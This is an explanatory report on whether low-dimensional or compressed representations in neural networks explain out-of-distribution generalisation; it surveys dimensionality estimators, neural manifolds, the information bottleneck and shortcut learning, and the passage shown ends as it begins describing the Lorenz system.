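# Whether low-dimensional emergent representations explain out-of-distribution generalisation in neural networks

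## What do low-dimensional representation and out-of-distribution generalisation mean?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is good performance by a machine-learning model on data from a different distribution than its training data. Ordinary generalisation is weaker, requiring only good performance on new examples from the same distribution, and it does not guarantee OOD generalisation. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among image classifiers trained under many different settings, some had nearly identical accuracy on familiar data but performed markedly differently on unfamiliar data.

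Accuracy on familiar data cannot account for such differences, so researchers have looked inside the networks. A layer of a neural network may contain thousands of units, yet across many inputs its activity often varies along only a few directions. This report examines the claim that this compression explains why a network succeeds on data unlike its training data. The idea has roots in neuroscience and information theory, and Rajpal and Goodman (2026) state it most directly in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*. They argue that a bottleneck, a narrow layer through which all information must pass to reach the output, is "necessary" for OOD generalisation in a task of predicting time series. They add that the useful representations are causally emergent, meaning roughly that a summary of the network's activity predicts its own future better than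 the summed contributions of the separate units do.

"Low-dimensional", "out-of-distribution" and "explains" all have several meanings in this literature, and the claim can hold under some of them and fail under others.

### Activity as a point in space

In a layer with N units, an input sets each unit to some level of activity. Those N numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit, and that point is the input's representation in the layer. A thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points, and researchers can study what the layer encodes by examining the cloud's shape.

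Neuroscientists describe brain recordings in the same way. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) uses "ambient dimension" for N, which counts the units but doesn't describe the cloud. The cloud usually fills very little of the space, because the number of quantities that vary in a task is far smaller than the number of neurons. For example, millions of neurons in the primary motor cortex control the few muscles involved in a movement.

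A latent variable is a hidden quantity that helps generate the observed data. In a film of a swinging pendulum, thousands of pixels change, but a single latent variable, the pendulum's angle, determines what each frame looks like. If neural activity changes smoothly with the latent variables, the representations lie on a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional counterpart, called the neural manifold. In one experiment that Jazayeri and Ostojic review, researchers recorded head-direction cells in mice and found that the population's activity lay on a ring, where position tracked the direction of the animal's head.

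The manifold hypothesis holds that many datasets with d raw dimensions, such as d pixels, lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*). It concerns the data before any network processes them. A greyscale photograph of 200 by 200 pixels is a point in a 40,000-dimensional space, where almost every point looks like static. Photographs of one cup on a turntable, under fixed lighting, trace a one-dimensional closed loop in that space. Many researchers credit this kind of structure with at least part of deep learning's success, because a learner that had to cover all 40,000 dimensions would need an impossible number of examples.

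The hypothesis remains in dispute. For images, the evidence that Schulte and Rügamer cite favours a union of separate manifolds, roughly one per class and each with its own dimension, over a single manifold. For text, the hypothesis has a formal problem because a language model's inputs come from a finite vocabulary, so its possible representations form a countable set of points, which strictly has dimension zero. The claim under examination concerns the representations a network forms, and low-dimensional data do not guarantee that these are low-dimensional, since a network can spread the data over more directions or compress them into fewer.

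### Counting dimensions

Linear measures start from the covariance matrix of the activity, an N-by-N table of how strongly each pair of units varies together. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ are the variances of the cloud along N perpendicular directions, the principal components. The participation ratio turns them into an effective count of directions:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

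If D of the eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count: one additional tiny eigenvalue barely changes it, whereas the rank, the number of nonzero eigenvalues, jumps by one. In noisy activity nearly every eigenvalue is a little above zero, which makes the plain rank useless. The numerical rank repairs this with a small threshold τ:

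$$r_\tau = \#\{\, i : s_i > \tau \,\}$$

Here the $s_i$ are the singular values of the covariance matrix, which are also its eigenvalues.

If a layer's covariance eigenvalues are 4, 4, 1 and 1, they sum to 10 and their squares sum to 34, so the participation ratio is 10²/34, or about 2.9. The rank is 4, and so is the numerical rank for any threshold below 1. Many researchers instead count the principal components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, which gives two for 80 per cent, three for 90 per cent and four for 95 per cent. All of these figures are correct. The participation ratio never exceeds the rank and falls below it whenever the variance is uneven, so two research groups can disagree about whether the same layer has compressed anything.

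Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates it takes to locate a point on the manifold, however curved the manifold is. One formal version, the pointwise dimension, depends on how quickly data accumulate around a point x as a small ball B(x, r) of radius r grows:

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

where μ(B) is the share of the data inside the ball. On a curve, doubling a small radius doubles the share. On a surface it quadruples the share, and on a d-dimensional manifold it multiplies the share by $2^d$.

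Nobody can take that limit with a finite sample, so estimators work with distances between neighbours. A popular one, TwoNN, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. If the n points give the ratios $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_n$, the estimate is

$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\log \rho_1 + \log \rho_2 + \dots + \log \rho_n}$$

In one dimension the second neighbour tends to be much farther away than the first. In many dimensions there is so much room at nearly the same distance that the two almost tie. The logarithm of the ratio averages 1/d, so at d = 10 the second neighbour is typically only about a tenth farther off. (The phrase "intrinsic dimension" sometimes refers to a network's trainable parameters instead of its activity. That is a separate quantity, parameter-space intrinsic dimension.)

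### The same ring, counted two ways

A flat circle needs one coordinate, an angle, and spans two linear dimensions. A ring of neural activity can span far more. Suppose many units divide up a circle of directions between them, and each responds only near its own preferred direction, with a bell-shaped response whose width σ is a fraction of the whole circle. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, worked out the covariance eigenvalues for this arrangement:

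$$\lambda_p \propto e^{-4\pi^2\sigma^2 p^2}, \qquad p = 0, \pm 1, \pm 2, \dots$$

The eigenvalues fall off more slowly when the tuning is narrower, and capturing 95 per cent of the variance takes about 0.44/σ principal components. The intrinsic dimension is 1 whatever the value of σ, so a linear method overestimates it only slightly at σ = 0.2, where it needs roughly 2 components, but greatly at σ = 0.01, where it needs 44. The participation ratio of the same eigenvalues is about 0.4/σ, or 40 at σ = 0.01.

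When the encoded direction is north, one small group of units is active, and when it is east, a different group is. Patterns for distant directions share no active units, so they lie at right angles to one another in activity space, and the ring they form does not fit into a flat subspace with few dimensions. Adding latent variables greatly widens the gap between their number and the linear dimension. For eight latent variables, even with broad tuning, De and Chaudhuri put the 95 per cent linear dimension above 600,000.

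Such a code is low-dimensional by one measure but not by another, so the claim that "low-dimensional representations generalise better" has no definite meaning without a specified measure. Jazayeri and Ostojic suggest that both measures matter because the intrinsic dimension reflects which variables the activity encodes, while the linear dimension, which they call the embedding dimension, reflects how the circuit processes them.

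### Errors in the estimates

The participation ratio comes out too low when researchers have few inputs or few units to work with. For P inputs and Q units, Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

Under this rule, a layer with a true participation ratio of 100 appears to have a ratio of about 59 when measured with 200 inputs and 500 units. The paper also supplies an estimator that removes most of this bias.

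Intrinsic dimension is harder to estimate. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how linear methods overestimate the dimension of curved manifolds, such as the ring, while nearest-neighbour methods underestimate it once the true value passes about 10, because the sample they need grows exponentially with the dimension. The paper's own estimator works better with small samples. It gave consistently low dimensions for recurrent networks trained on 20 simple cognitive tasks and a high dimension for the responses of mouse visual cortex to natural images, so neither kind of finding is merely an artefact of bad estimators.

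Schulte and Rügamer raise a more serious objection: the popular estimators do not track the intrinsic dimension of a network's layers at all, even allowing for a steady bias. In many vision and language models the estimates rise through the early layers and fall in the later ones. A true rise is impossible. Almost all network layers are Lipschitz maps, which means that two outputs can be at most some constant L times as far apart as the two inputs were. A ball of radius r around an input therefore lands inside a ball of radius Lr around its image. The larger ball must hold at least as much of the data as the original one did, and this prevents the pointwise dimension from going up. (For the self-attention layers in language models the argument requires bounded inputs, which is a mild condition.)

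In the models that Schulte and Rügamer examined, TwoNN estimates track the entropy of the eigenvalues, which measures how evenly variance spreads across linear directions. In practice, this makes TwoNN more similar to the participation ratio than its definition suggests.

Part of the trouble is that the theorem is about vanishingly small distances, while the estimators use the distances between actual samples. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the example of multiplying one coordinate of a manifold by a large factor, which reduces the measured dimension to one although the other coordinates are still there. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, produced the effect deliberately by adding a random brightness to each image in a set of handwritten digits, which lowered the estimated dimension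 of the inputs from about 13 to about 3. An early layer that removes this added brightness will raise the estimate again without adding any dimensions.

The make-up of the dataset can also reverse a comparison of estimated dimensions. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared nouns and prepositions in the language model Qwen3-8B. Nouns had the higher estimated dimension at nearly every layer. But when both classes had 25 distinct words and 400 occurrences of each word, prepositions had the higher estimate. In a dataset with few distinct words, a point's nearest neighbours are the same word in other contexts, but with many distinct words they are other words, so the estimator measures a different cloud of points. This change begins when the number of neighbours the estimator uses equals the number of occurrences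 of each word.

### Intrinsic dimension and ordinary test accuracy

The most influential evidence linking intrinsic dimension to generalisation predates most of these warnings. Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in about 1,000 categories. In the last hidden layer, which had between 512 and 4,096 units, the estimated dimension ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Networks with lower estimates made fewer errors on test images, with a correlation of 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 within the ResNet family.

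Linear counts did not show this. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, about 200 principal components were needed to cover 90 per cent of the variance, while the TwoNN estimate was about 18. The linear count also changed across the layers in much the same way whether or not the network had been trained. Ansuini and colleagues also trained a small network on digits with shuffled labels. It fitted its training set perfectly but did no better than chance on test images, and its estimated dimension grew through the later layers, whereas a normally trained network's shrank.

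The correlation of 0.94 is informative despite the doubts about TwoNN, because the estimate ranks the networks well even if it is not really the dimension of a manifold. But the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the correlation is not evidence about any kind of OOD data. The networks also differed in both architecture and depth, so some third property may make the better ones both more accurate and more compressed.

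### Four kinds of unfamiliar data

Researchers apply the label "out-of-distribution" to at least four different changes between training and test.

- Altered inputs with the same labels: the classes stay as they were and the pictures change, through fog, a different camera, or drawings in place of photographs.
- New classes, tested with a new linear probe. Chou and colleagues, for instance, trained networks on the ten classes of the image collection CIFAR-10 and tested them on the different classes of CIFAR-100.
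- New combinations of familiar factors. The training set has red squares, red circles and blue circles, and the test set has blue squares.
- New systems that share a structure with the old ones. Rajpal and Goodman train a network to predict some dynamical systems and test it on others it has never met, all of them with three latent variables.

Rajpal and Goodman also test on unseen rotations of the training systems. This test is closest to altering the inputs while keeping the labels the same, except that the correct answer, the next value of the series, rotates with the input.

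A representation may work well for one of these changes but not for another. For example, a network that has kept only what separates cats from dogs might classify foggy images well but be of little use for telling dog breeds apart. Chou and colleagues note that earlier findings on unfamiliar data conflict. One group found that the collapse of each class towards a single point can carry over to new classes, given enough training classes and samples, while another found that more diverse and less correlated features improved OOD performance.

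A network trained on ten classes has no output for an eleventh, so researchers usually test it on new classes with a linear probe. They freeze the network, feed it labelled examples of the new classes and record the representation $z$ of each, often from the last layer before the output. They then train a linear classifier on these representations. The classifier computes a score $w_c \cdot z + b_c$ for each class $c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. It can only draw flat boundaries between classes, so its accuracy measures how well flat boundaries can separate the new classes in the representation space.

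The probe learns from labelled examples of the new classes, so high probe accuracy shows that the old representation is reusable, but not that the network can handle the new data unaided. Jazayeri and Ostojic similarly warn that being able to decode a variable from neural activity with a linear readout is no reason to assume that the brain relies on such a readout. Likewise, an artificial network's output may not depend on the information a probe can find.

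### Three senses of "explains"

Rajpal and Goodman write that emergent structure "reliably predicts" generalisation performance, that a bottleneck is "necessary" for it, and that the ability to generalise in this way "may explain" why brains need neural manifolds. They also say their findings support a causal role for learned representations. These claims differ in strength, and evidence for one may not support the others.

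Low dimension predicts generalisation if, across a range of networks, knowing a network's dimension helps in guessing how well it generalises. A correlation is enough, and it can be useful without explaining the mechanism. Chou and colleagues compare such measures to medical markers such as cholesterol, which doctors linked to the risk of heart disease well before anybody had mapped the biochemistry.

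Low-dimensional representations are necessary for generalisation only if no network of the relevant kind generalises without them, so a single counterexample refutes the claim. Rajpal and Goodman acknowledge published evidence that networks can generalise without compressing their inputs, but they do not answer it. Their claim of necessity can therefore hold at most for the kind of network and task they studied.

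Low dimension causes generalisation if changing the dimension, and nothing else of importance, changes how well the network generalises. A correlation between the two is not enough to show this. In the shuffled-label experiment, shuffling the labels made generalisation impossible and also raised the dimension, so high dimension coincided with failure although the shuffling caused both. To show that dimension itself affects generalisation, an experimenter has to raise or lower it directly while keeping the training data, the architecture and the number of trainable weights as constant as possible. Even a positive result would not show that low dimension is necessary, since a narrow layer might help one network while another performs as well by other means.

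## Why might compression help a network on unfamiliar data?

There is a serious argument that low dimension improves generalisation and does not merely accompany it. High-dimensional inputs often come from a few latent variables. A network that must compress its inputs into a small representation cannot keep the accidental details of each training example, so it does best by keeping the latent variables that matter for its task. Covering the range of a few variables takes far fewer examples than covering the range of many. If unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data only in details the network has discarded, their representations fall among those of familiar inputs, where the network's output is already accurate.

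Neuroscientists have observed that brains, which cope well with new situations, often have low-dimensional activity. Information theory also gives a reason why compression should help.

### Manifolds in the brain

*Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* describes two ways researchers interpret neural manifolds. The cautious view is that a manifold is a convenient summary of recordings in which the activity of many connected neurons rises and falls together. The bolder view is that it reveals simpler dynamics that really take place in a latent space. Perich, Narain and Gallego (2025), in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, are close to the bolder view. They take a manifold to describe something biological, the collective states that a population of neurons can reach given its wiring and the animal's behaviour.

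If the bolder reading is right, disturbing activity on the manifold should change behaviour. Rajpal and Goodman cite several experiments of this kind. Researchers manipulated head orientation in fruit flies by using light to perturb neurons in the ring that encodes it. Similar interventions in mice affected motor timing and adaptive learning. Sadtler and colleagues used a brain-computer interface with monkeys, which let them require particular patterns of neural activity by choosing how activity translated into movement. According to *Neural manifolds*, an essay in The Transmitter defending the manifold view, they showed that the manifold limits how monkeys can change their own population activity.

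Decoding experiments add evidence that low-dimensional activity patterns are stable. Rajpal and Goodman cite work in which a fixed linear decoder could still read a monkey's behaviour from these patterns up to years after the initial training. Another study they cite decoded behaviour across different individuals of the worm *C. elegans*. The patterns are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one recording session.

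The manifold view has also helped explain how the same neurons can serve two functions. Neurons in the motor cortex are active both while an animal prepares a movement and while it makes the movement, so something must keep the arm still during preparation. Kaufman and colleagues found that the two processes occupy perpendicular directions in activity space, an arrangement that can't be found by looking at any one neuron alone. The essay's sequel, The Transmitter's *Neural population-based approaches have opened new windows into neural computations and behavior*, counts this result among the approach's first successes. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' departures from their resting rates. If one neuron rises by 5 and the other falls by 5, the sum is zero and the arm stays still, but if both rise by 5, the muscle receives 10.

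All this is good evidence that low-dimensional activity drives behaviour. It is only indirect evidence about generalisation, because the activity could drive behaviour without its low dimension helping in unfamiliar situations.

An artificial network allows a more direct test. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a network controlling an agent that must stop at a rewarded location. The experimenters convert the network's activity into principal component values, clamp chosen components, and convert the values back into the activity of individual units. The first 4 components were enough to track location, but the agent performed worse with only those. It needed the first 15 to collect more than 99 per cent of the rewards, and more than 35 when its speeds were drawn from a new distribution. The third component,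 one of the largest, seemed to matter only when the speeds differed from those in training.

The leading components did steer behaviour, as the manifold view predicts. But unfamiliar speeds required more than twice as many dimensions as familiar ones, so keeping only those required for the training conditions would have removed dimensions needed for the unfamiliar speeds. This result comes from one network on one task, but it is evidence against the simple version of the argument, and it comes from the kind of intervention most needed to test the argument.

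### Objections to the manifold view

Some of the low-dimensional structure may be an artefact of the analysis. Activity that changes gradually over time tends to form an arc when plotted on its first two principal components, even if nothing in the circuit confines it to a curve. Rajpal and Goodman acknowledge this "horseshoe effect" and suggest comparing the recordings with null models that share their simpler statistical properties but have no special structure.

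One such comparison counts against the claim that low dimension is special. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, modelled a population whose connection strengths are random numbers with mean zero and variance $g^2/N$, where N is the number of neurons and g sets the overall strength. Without outside input, such a network is chaotic when g is above 1. The participation ratio their theory predicts was consistent with recordings from primate motor cortex. Much of the agreement may come from the shortness of the recordings. Cortical activity takes roughly 100 milliseconds to become independent of its earlier state and a reaching movement lasts about a second, so one reach supplies about ten independent samples, which can span no more than about ten dimensions however many neurons the experimenters record.

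Zhao and colleagues propose more sensitive tests, such as comparing how the cloud of activity is oriented in two behavioural contexts, rather than concluding that manifolds are illusory. In some circuits, researchers have also traced the manifold to the wiring. *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) gives the fly's navigation system as a clear case, because the geometry of its activity mirrors the layout of the neurons in the brain. These are good defences of manifolds, but we still can't infer useful learning from low dimension, since an untrained random network can have low-dimensional activity too.

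A different problem is that many manifolds are curved, which can make their linear dimension much higher than their intrinsic one, as in the ring of narrowly tuned neurons. De and Chaudhuri show that such cases are common. Place cells, for example, respond when an animal is in a particular area, which can be less than 1 per cent of a large environment. The linear dimension also grows exponentially with the number of latent variables when each neuron's response is a product of separate factors, as when attention scales up the response to a stimulus.

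Defenders of the manifold view can accept all of this because, according to The Transmitter's essay, the framework requires only a low intrinsic dimension, and the activity may spread over as many linear dimensions as there are neurons. This argument defends the manifold view in neuroscience but weakens the analogy with artificial bottlenecks, because a layer with k units limits the linear dimension to k. If brains generalise with codes that have few latent variables but thousands of linear dimensions, their success is not evidence that adding a narrow layer to a network will help it.

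Finally, a manifold may not represent the whole population of neurons. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) found that, in recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen subset of about 5 per cent of the neurons could bring standard measures of population activity close to their maximum. They also trained networks to classify handwritten digits, some with an extra term in the training objective that pushed each unit to specialise in one digit. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5 per cent of digits correctly, and standard measures of representational similarity did not distinguish them. On heavily blurred digits, however, the ordinary networks were 31.8 per cent accurate and the specialised ones 28.2 per cent.

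Bertram and colleagues think their results limit what population measures can show but don't refute them. The Transmitter's essay adds that the manifold view never denied the importance of single neurons. Both points are fair, but the results on blurred digits still count against any strong claim that population geometry explains OOD performance. The two kinds of network had nearly the same geometry by the usual measures but performed differently on altered inputs, though by only 3.6 percentage points.

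### The information bottleneck

The manifold view gives little reason why compression should help. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek supplied one in 2000 with the information bottleneck. Let X be the input, Y the label or other quantity to predict, and Z the representation. The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. In the notation of *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), the best representation minimises

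$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IB}} = I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

The first term penalises keeping information about the input, and the second, weighted by β, rewards keeping information about the label. At β = 5, one bit about the label offsets the penalty for five bits about the input.

When a network is trained to tell cups from jugs, each training photograph has its own pattern of camera noise. A large network could use that pattern to identify the photograph and output its label. It would then do perfectly on the training set, but the noise patterns would be useless on new photographs. The bottleneck objective penalises every bit a representation keeps, whether it encodes noise or the outline of the object, but the outline helps with every photograph. If the objective rewards information that holds across the whole distribution and not just in the sample, discarding the noise removes one way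 to overfit.

There is some evidence that prediction alone can favour the right variables. In *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations*, a network learned to predict what an agent would observe as it moved through a simulated environment. After training, the first three principal components encoded the agent's position and the next two its orientation. The first three did not encode the average colour picked up by the agent's sensors, even though colour was part of its observations.

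Bits and dimensions are different things, however. One unit with 1,024 distinguishable levels of activity carries up to 10 bits, and so do ten units that are each either on or off. A narrow layer restricts the number of directions but need not restrict the information much, unless noise or limited precision makes nearby levels indistinguishable. The theory therefore supports low-dimensional representations only where fewer dimensions really do mean fewer bits. (Rajpal and Goodman use a bottleneck in both senses: their network has a narrow layer, and they separately calculate the information-bottleneck loss with β = 1.)

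### Whether networks compress, and whether they need to

Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the idea to deep learning in 2015 and proposed that training has two phases. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes these as a fitting phase, in which information about the label rises, followed by a compression phase, in which irrelevant information about the input falls. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in feedforward networks in 2017. Supporters argued that the compression phase was unique to deep networks and helped explain why they generalise.

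Saxe and colleagues disputed this. They found that the compression phase depended on the units' activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. The phase appeared with tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, but not with ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. The ReLU networks still generalised well.

A tanh unit's output levels off for large inputs, which can look like compression. To estimate information, researchers often sort each unit's output into bins, say of width 0.1. Early in training, two images might give a tanh unit inputs of 0.3 and 0.5. Its outputs are then 0.29 and 0.46, which fall into different bins. If the weights grow tenfold, the inputs become 3 and 5 and the outputs 0.995 and 0.9999. Both outputs now fall into the top bin, so the measured information drops, whether or not the network has learned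 to discard irrelevant detail. A ReLU unit would output 3 and 5, which still fall into different bins.

*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) concludes from the later evidence that networks can generalise well without clear compression, and can compress while generalising poorly. Defenders of the bottleneck have responded to such evidence by changing the measure. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the bottleneck in terms of synergy, the extra predictive power that inputs have together but not separately, and reports clear compression phases in many settings where the standard version shows none. The new version may describe training better, but the ReLU result is still a counterexample to the claim that networks must reduce I(X;Z) to generalise.

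There is also a gap in the theory itself, because the classical objective takes no account of where the encoder, the map from inputs to representations, came from. Imagine an encoder that stores every training image in its weights and outputs one bit, the memorised label. The representation of a training image could hardly be smaller, yet the output for a new image is arbitrary. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, credit Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues with finding an encoder of this type, and they show which term is missing. For m training inputs $X^m$, their representations $Z^m$ and a learned encoder φ,

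$$I(X^m; Z^m) \le I(X^m; Z^m \mid \varphi) + I(X^m; \varphi)$$

The first term on the right is the classical penalty, with the encoder held fixed. The second measures how much the encoder itself depends on the training inputs, and is very large for a lookup table. Kawaguchi and colleagues obtained the first rigorous generalisation guarantee based on the information bottleneck by adding a similar term. Yang and colleagues prove that this term can't exceed the number of bits needed to describe the network's parameters. A guarantee therefore requires both a small representation and a simple encoder.

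Their own measure of complexity, calculated from the training run, had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This gives some support to the idea that compression, in a broad sense, helps generalisation. However, the measure concerns compression of what the whole network has learned, not of the activity in one layer, and the results cover only new examples from the training distribution.

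### How many examples it takes to cover a space

The most concrete argument for low dimension is that it reduces the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose each latent variable runs from 0 to 1 and a learner needs ten examples along each axis. That takes $10^3$ (a thousand) examples in three dimensions and $10^{10}$ (ten billion) in ten. With 10,000 examples, a learner gets about 21 per axis in three dimensions but only 2.5 in ten. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* notes that neuroscientists face the same problem, because describing the patterns of activity in a population may take exponentially many parameters in the worst case. Thirty neurons that are each on or off have more than a billion possible patterns.

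A simple bound shows what the coverage achieves. Suppose the correct output f changes by at most L for each unit of distance:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

A learner that copies the answer of the nearest training example then makes an error of at most L times the distance to that example. With ten evenly spaced examples per axis, each at the centre of its own cell, every point in the cube is within $0.05\sqrt{d}$ of a training example. In three dimensions this is about 0.087, so a thousand examples guarantee an error below 0.09L everywhere in the cube.

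This calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of compression. If ten-dimensional inputs already lie on a three-dimensional manifold, a thousand examples can cover it without compression by the network, because the space around the manifold is empty and needs no examples. Compression reduces the number of examples needed when the inputs also vary in the other seven dimensions but that variation doesn't affect the answer.

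More importantly, the guarantee covers only the region between known points. Suppose there is one latent variable, and the examples lie between 0 and 1, where the correct output equals the input. One function that fits them continues to equal the input beyond 1, and another stays flat at 1. Neither changes faster than L = 1 allows, but at an input of 2 they give answers of 2 and 1. Even in this one-dimensional problem, more examples between 0 and 1 would not help to choose between them, so a low dimension does not ensure correct predictions outside the range of the examples.

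In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) prove a limit on how well linear classifiers can generalise. If there is a gap between the two classes in the training data, more than one flat boundary fits through it. These boundaries disagree somewhere outside the training data, and no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the right answer there. In linear regression, some methods can extrapolate without limit given enough varied training environments. This is possible because the relationship is assumed to be linear, an assumption that would help in ten dimensions as well as in three.

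Compression can nevertheless turn some extrapolation problems into interpolation problems, which is the best reason to expect it to help on unfamiliar data. Suppose the answer depends on an object's position but not on its brightness, and brightness ranges from 0 to 1 in training and reaches 5 in testing. The test inputs lie far outside the training data when both variables are represented, but a code that keeps only position places them among the training examples, so the sample-size guarantee applies to them.

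Compression can help a network handle unfamiliar brightness levels only if the compressed representation still ignores brightness at those levels. If brightness varied during training, there was some pressure on the network to ignore it. If brightness was constant, a representation that added a large multiple of it would have fitted the training data just as well, because the network could have cancelled the constant amount with an offset.

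### When the code keeps the wrong feature

Position was the right variable to keep because the answer depended on it in both training and testing. A compressed code is learned without the test distribution, so it can only keep what was useful in training. Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels using two features, background and shape. In training, the background indicates the correct animal 95 per cent of the time and the shape 90 per cent, with independent errors. If the network has room for only one feature, it will do best in training by keeping the background.

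If the background correlation reverses, so that most cows stand on sand and most camels on grass, the background indicates the correct animal only 5 per cent of the time, and the network's accuracy falls from 95 to 5 per cent. A network that had kept the shape would still be right 90 per cent of the time.

The information bottleneck objective also favours the background. If the two animals are equally common, keeping either feature alone takes one bit. The background gives about 0.71 bits of information about the label and the shape about 0.53, so the background scores higher at any positive β. Keeping both takes about 1.58 bits and gives 0.83 bits about the label. Among codes that simply keep or drop each feature, the objective is highest for the background alone when β is between about 1.4 and 5.1. Above 5.1, it is highest for keeping both, because the label information added by the shape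 outweighs the extra bits needed to keep it.

The missing dimension does not fully explain the failure. A network that keeps both features and weighs them as well as the training data allow should still follow the background whenever the two disagree, because the background is more reliable in training. Its accuracy would then be 95 per cent in training and 5 per cent after the reversal, the same as with the background alone. The second dimension becomes useful when somebody can train a new readout. If the background became unrelated to the animal, a linear probe on the two-feature code could still reach 90 per cent, whereas one on the background code could do no better than chance. A similar loss of information may partly explain why heavily compressed image models often transfer poorly to new classes.

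The argument from compression therefore also assumes that the dimensions a network retains are the ones that stay predictive when the distribution changes. Having few dimensions does not guarantee this. If the two percentages were swapped, the same one-dimensional code would keep the shape, and the reversal would not affect it.

Ahuja and colleagues identify conditions under which the premise holds. If the stable features, such as shape, carry all the information about the label that the input contains, the background takes up bits without adding any, so a bottleneck removes it. Their proof for linear classification also requires the training data to cover the range of stable features that will appear in testing. In the cow and camel example above, the background added information about the label that the shape lacked, so a bottleneck would tend to keep it. For such cases, Ahuja and colleagues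 add a second constraint, which uses several training environments and favours features whose relationship with the label is the same in all of them.

Their experiments, which penalised the variance of the classifier's output as a stand-in for its information content, fit this division. On a synthetic task where the stable features were fully informative, the penalty cut the error under shift from 0.42 to 0.00 with three training environments. On another, where the stable features were only partly informative, the error was 0.48 without the penalty and 0.49 with it. A bottleneck can therefore help greatly against misleading features or not at all, depending on whether the stable features are fully informative, which is usually unknown in advance.

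### Shortcuts and gradient starvation

Features like the background are often called shortcuts. Trained networks rely on them even when other features are enough to predict the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks that should be easy, in which the stable feature determines the label perfectly and a linear boundary is enough to separate the classes. In one task, they added a two-valued "background colour" to handwritten digits and reversed its relationship with the label at test time. The more strongly colour and label were correlated in training, the worse the classifier did after the reversal, even though the digits alone were enough for perfect accuracy.

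Part of the explanation lies in how training proceeds. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual objective for classification. With two classes, the learning signal from an example is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where m is the margin, a measure of how confidently the network gives the right answer. At m = 0 the signal is 0.5. Suppose the network learns the colour first and this raises the margin to 5. The signal drops to 0.0067, little more than 1 per cent of its earlier value, and the shape has to be learned from what remains. The paper proves for a simplified two-feature case that making the stronger feature stronger still reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

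Starvation can occur in a network with plenty of spare units, so a wide layer does not guarantee that the network will learn many features. Starvation can also help when the dominant feature stays predictive, because ignoring the weaker features then protects the network from overfitting, as the argument for compression implies.

In the paper's main test on coloured digits, the colour matched the label 90 per cent of the time in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent of the time in testing. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, no network could use the shape to score above 75 per cent. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7 per cent. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which stops one feature from running away with the training signal, raised it to 68.4 per cent. A method that uses the differences between training environments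 to find stable features reached 67.1 per cent. (All the methods had access to the test environment for choosing their settings, so these figures show what is possible more than what a user could expect.)

The two successful methods treated colour, the misleading feature, differently. The network that compared environments ignored it. The network with the output penalty had still learned colour, since it did as badly as the ordinary network, at 9.4 per cent, on coloured images with no digit in them. But it had also learned shape, which was reliable, and it was less confident about colour, so shape could outweigh it.

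Rajpal and Goodman's inputs are a rotated copy of three latent variables with random noise added. They contain no planted shortcut of this kind, so the task is a favourable test of the premise that a compressed code keeps the right dimensions.

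## What did the bottleneck experiment on recurrent networks show?

Rajpal and Goodman embedded simulated three-variable systems in ten-dimensional inputs, so they knew the latent variables exactly. Only networks with a bottleneck could predict the next input for orientations of the data, and for whole systems, that were absent from training.

This contrast is the main evidence for the claim that OOD generalisation depends on a low-dimensional representation. But factors other than low dimensionality could also explain it, and the published details are too sparse to rule them out.

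### Three variables inside ten-dimensional data

The best known of the simulated systems is the Lorenz system:

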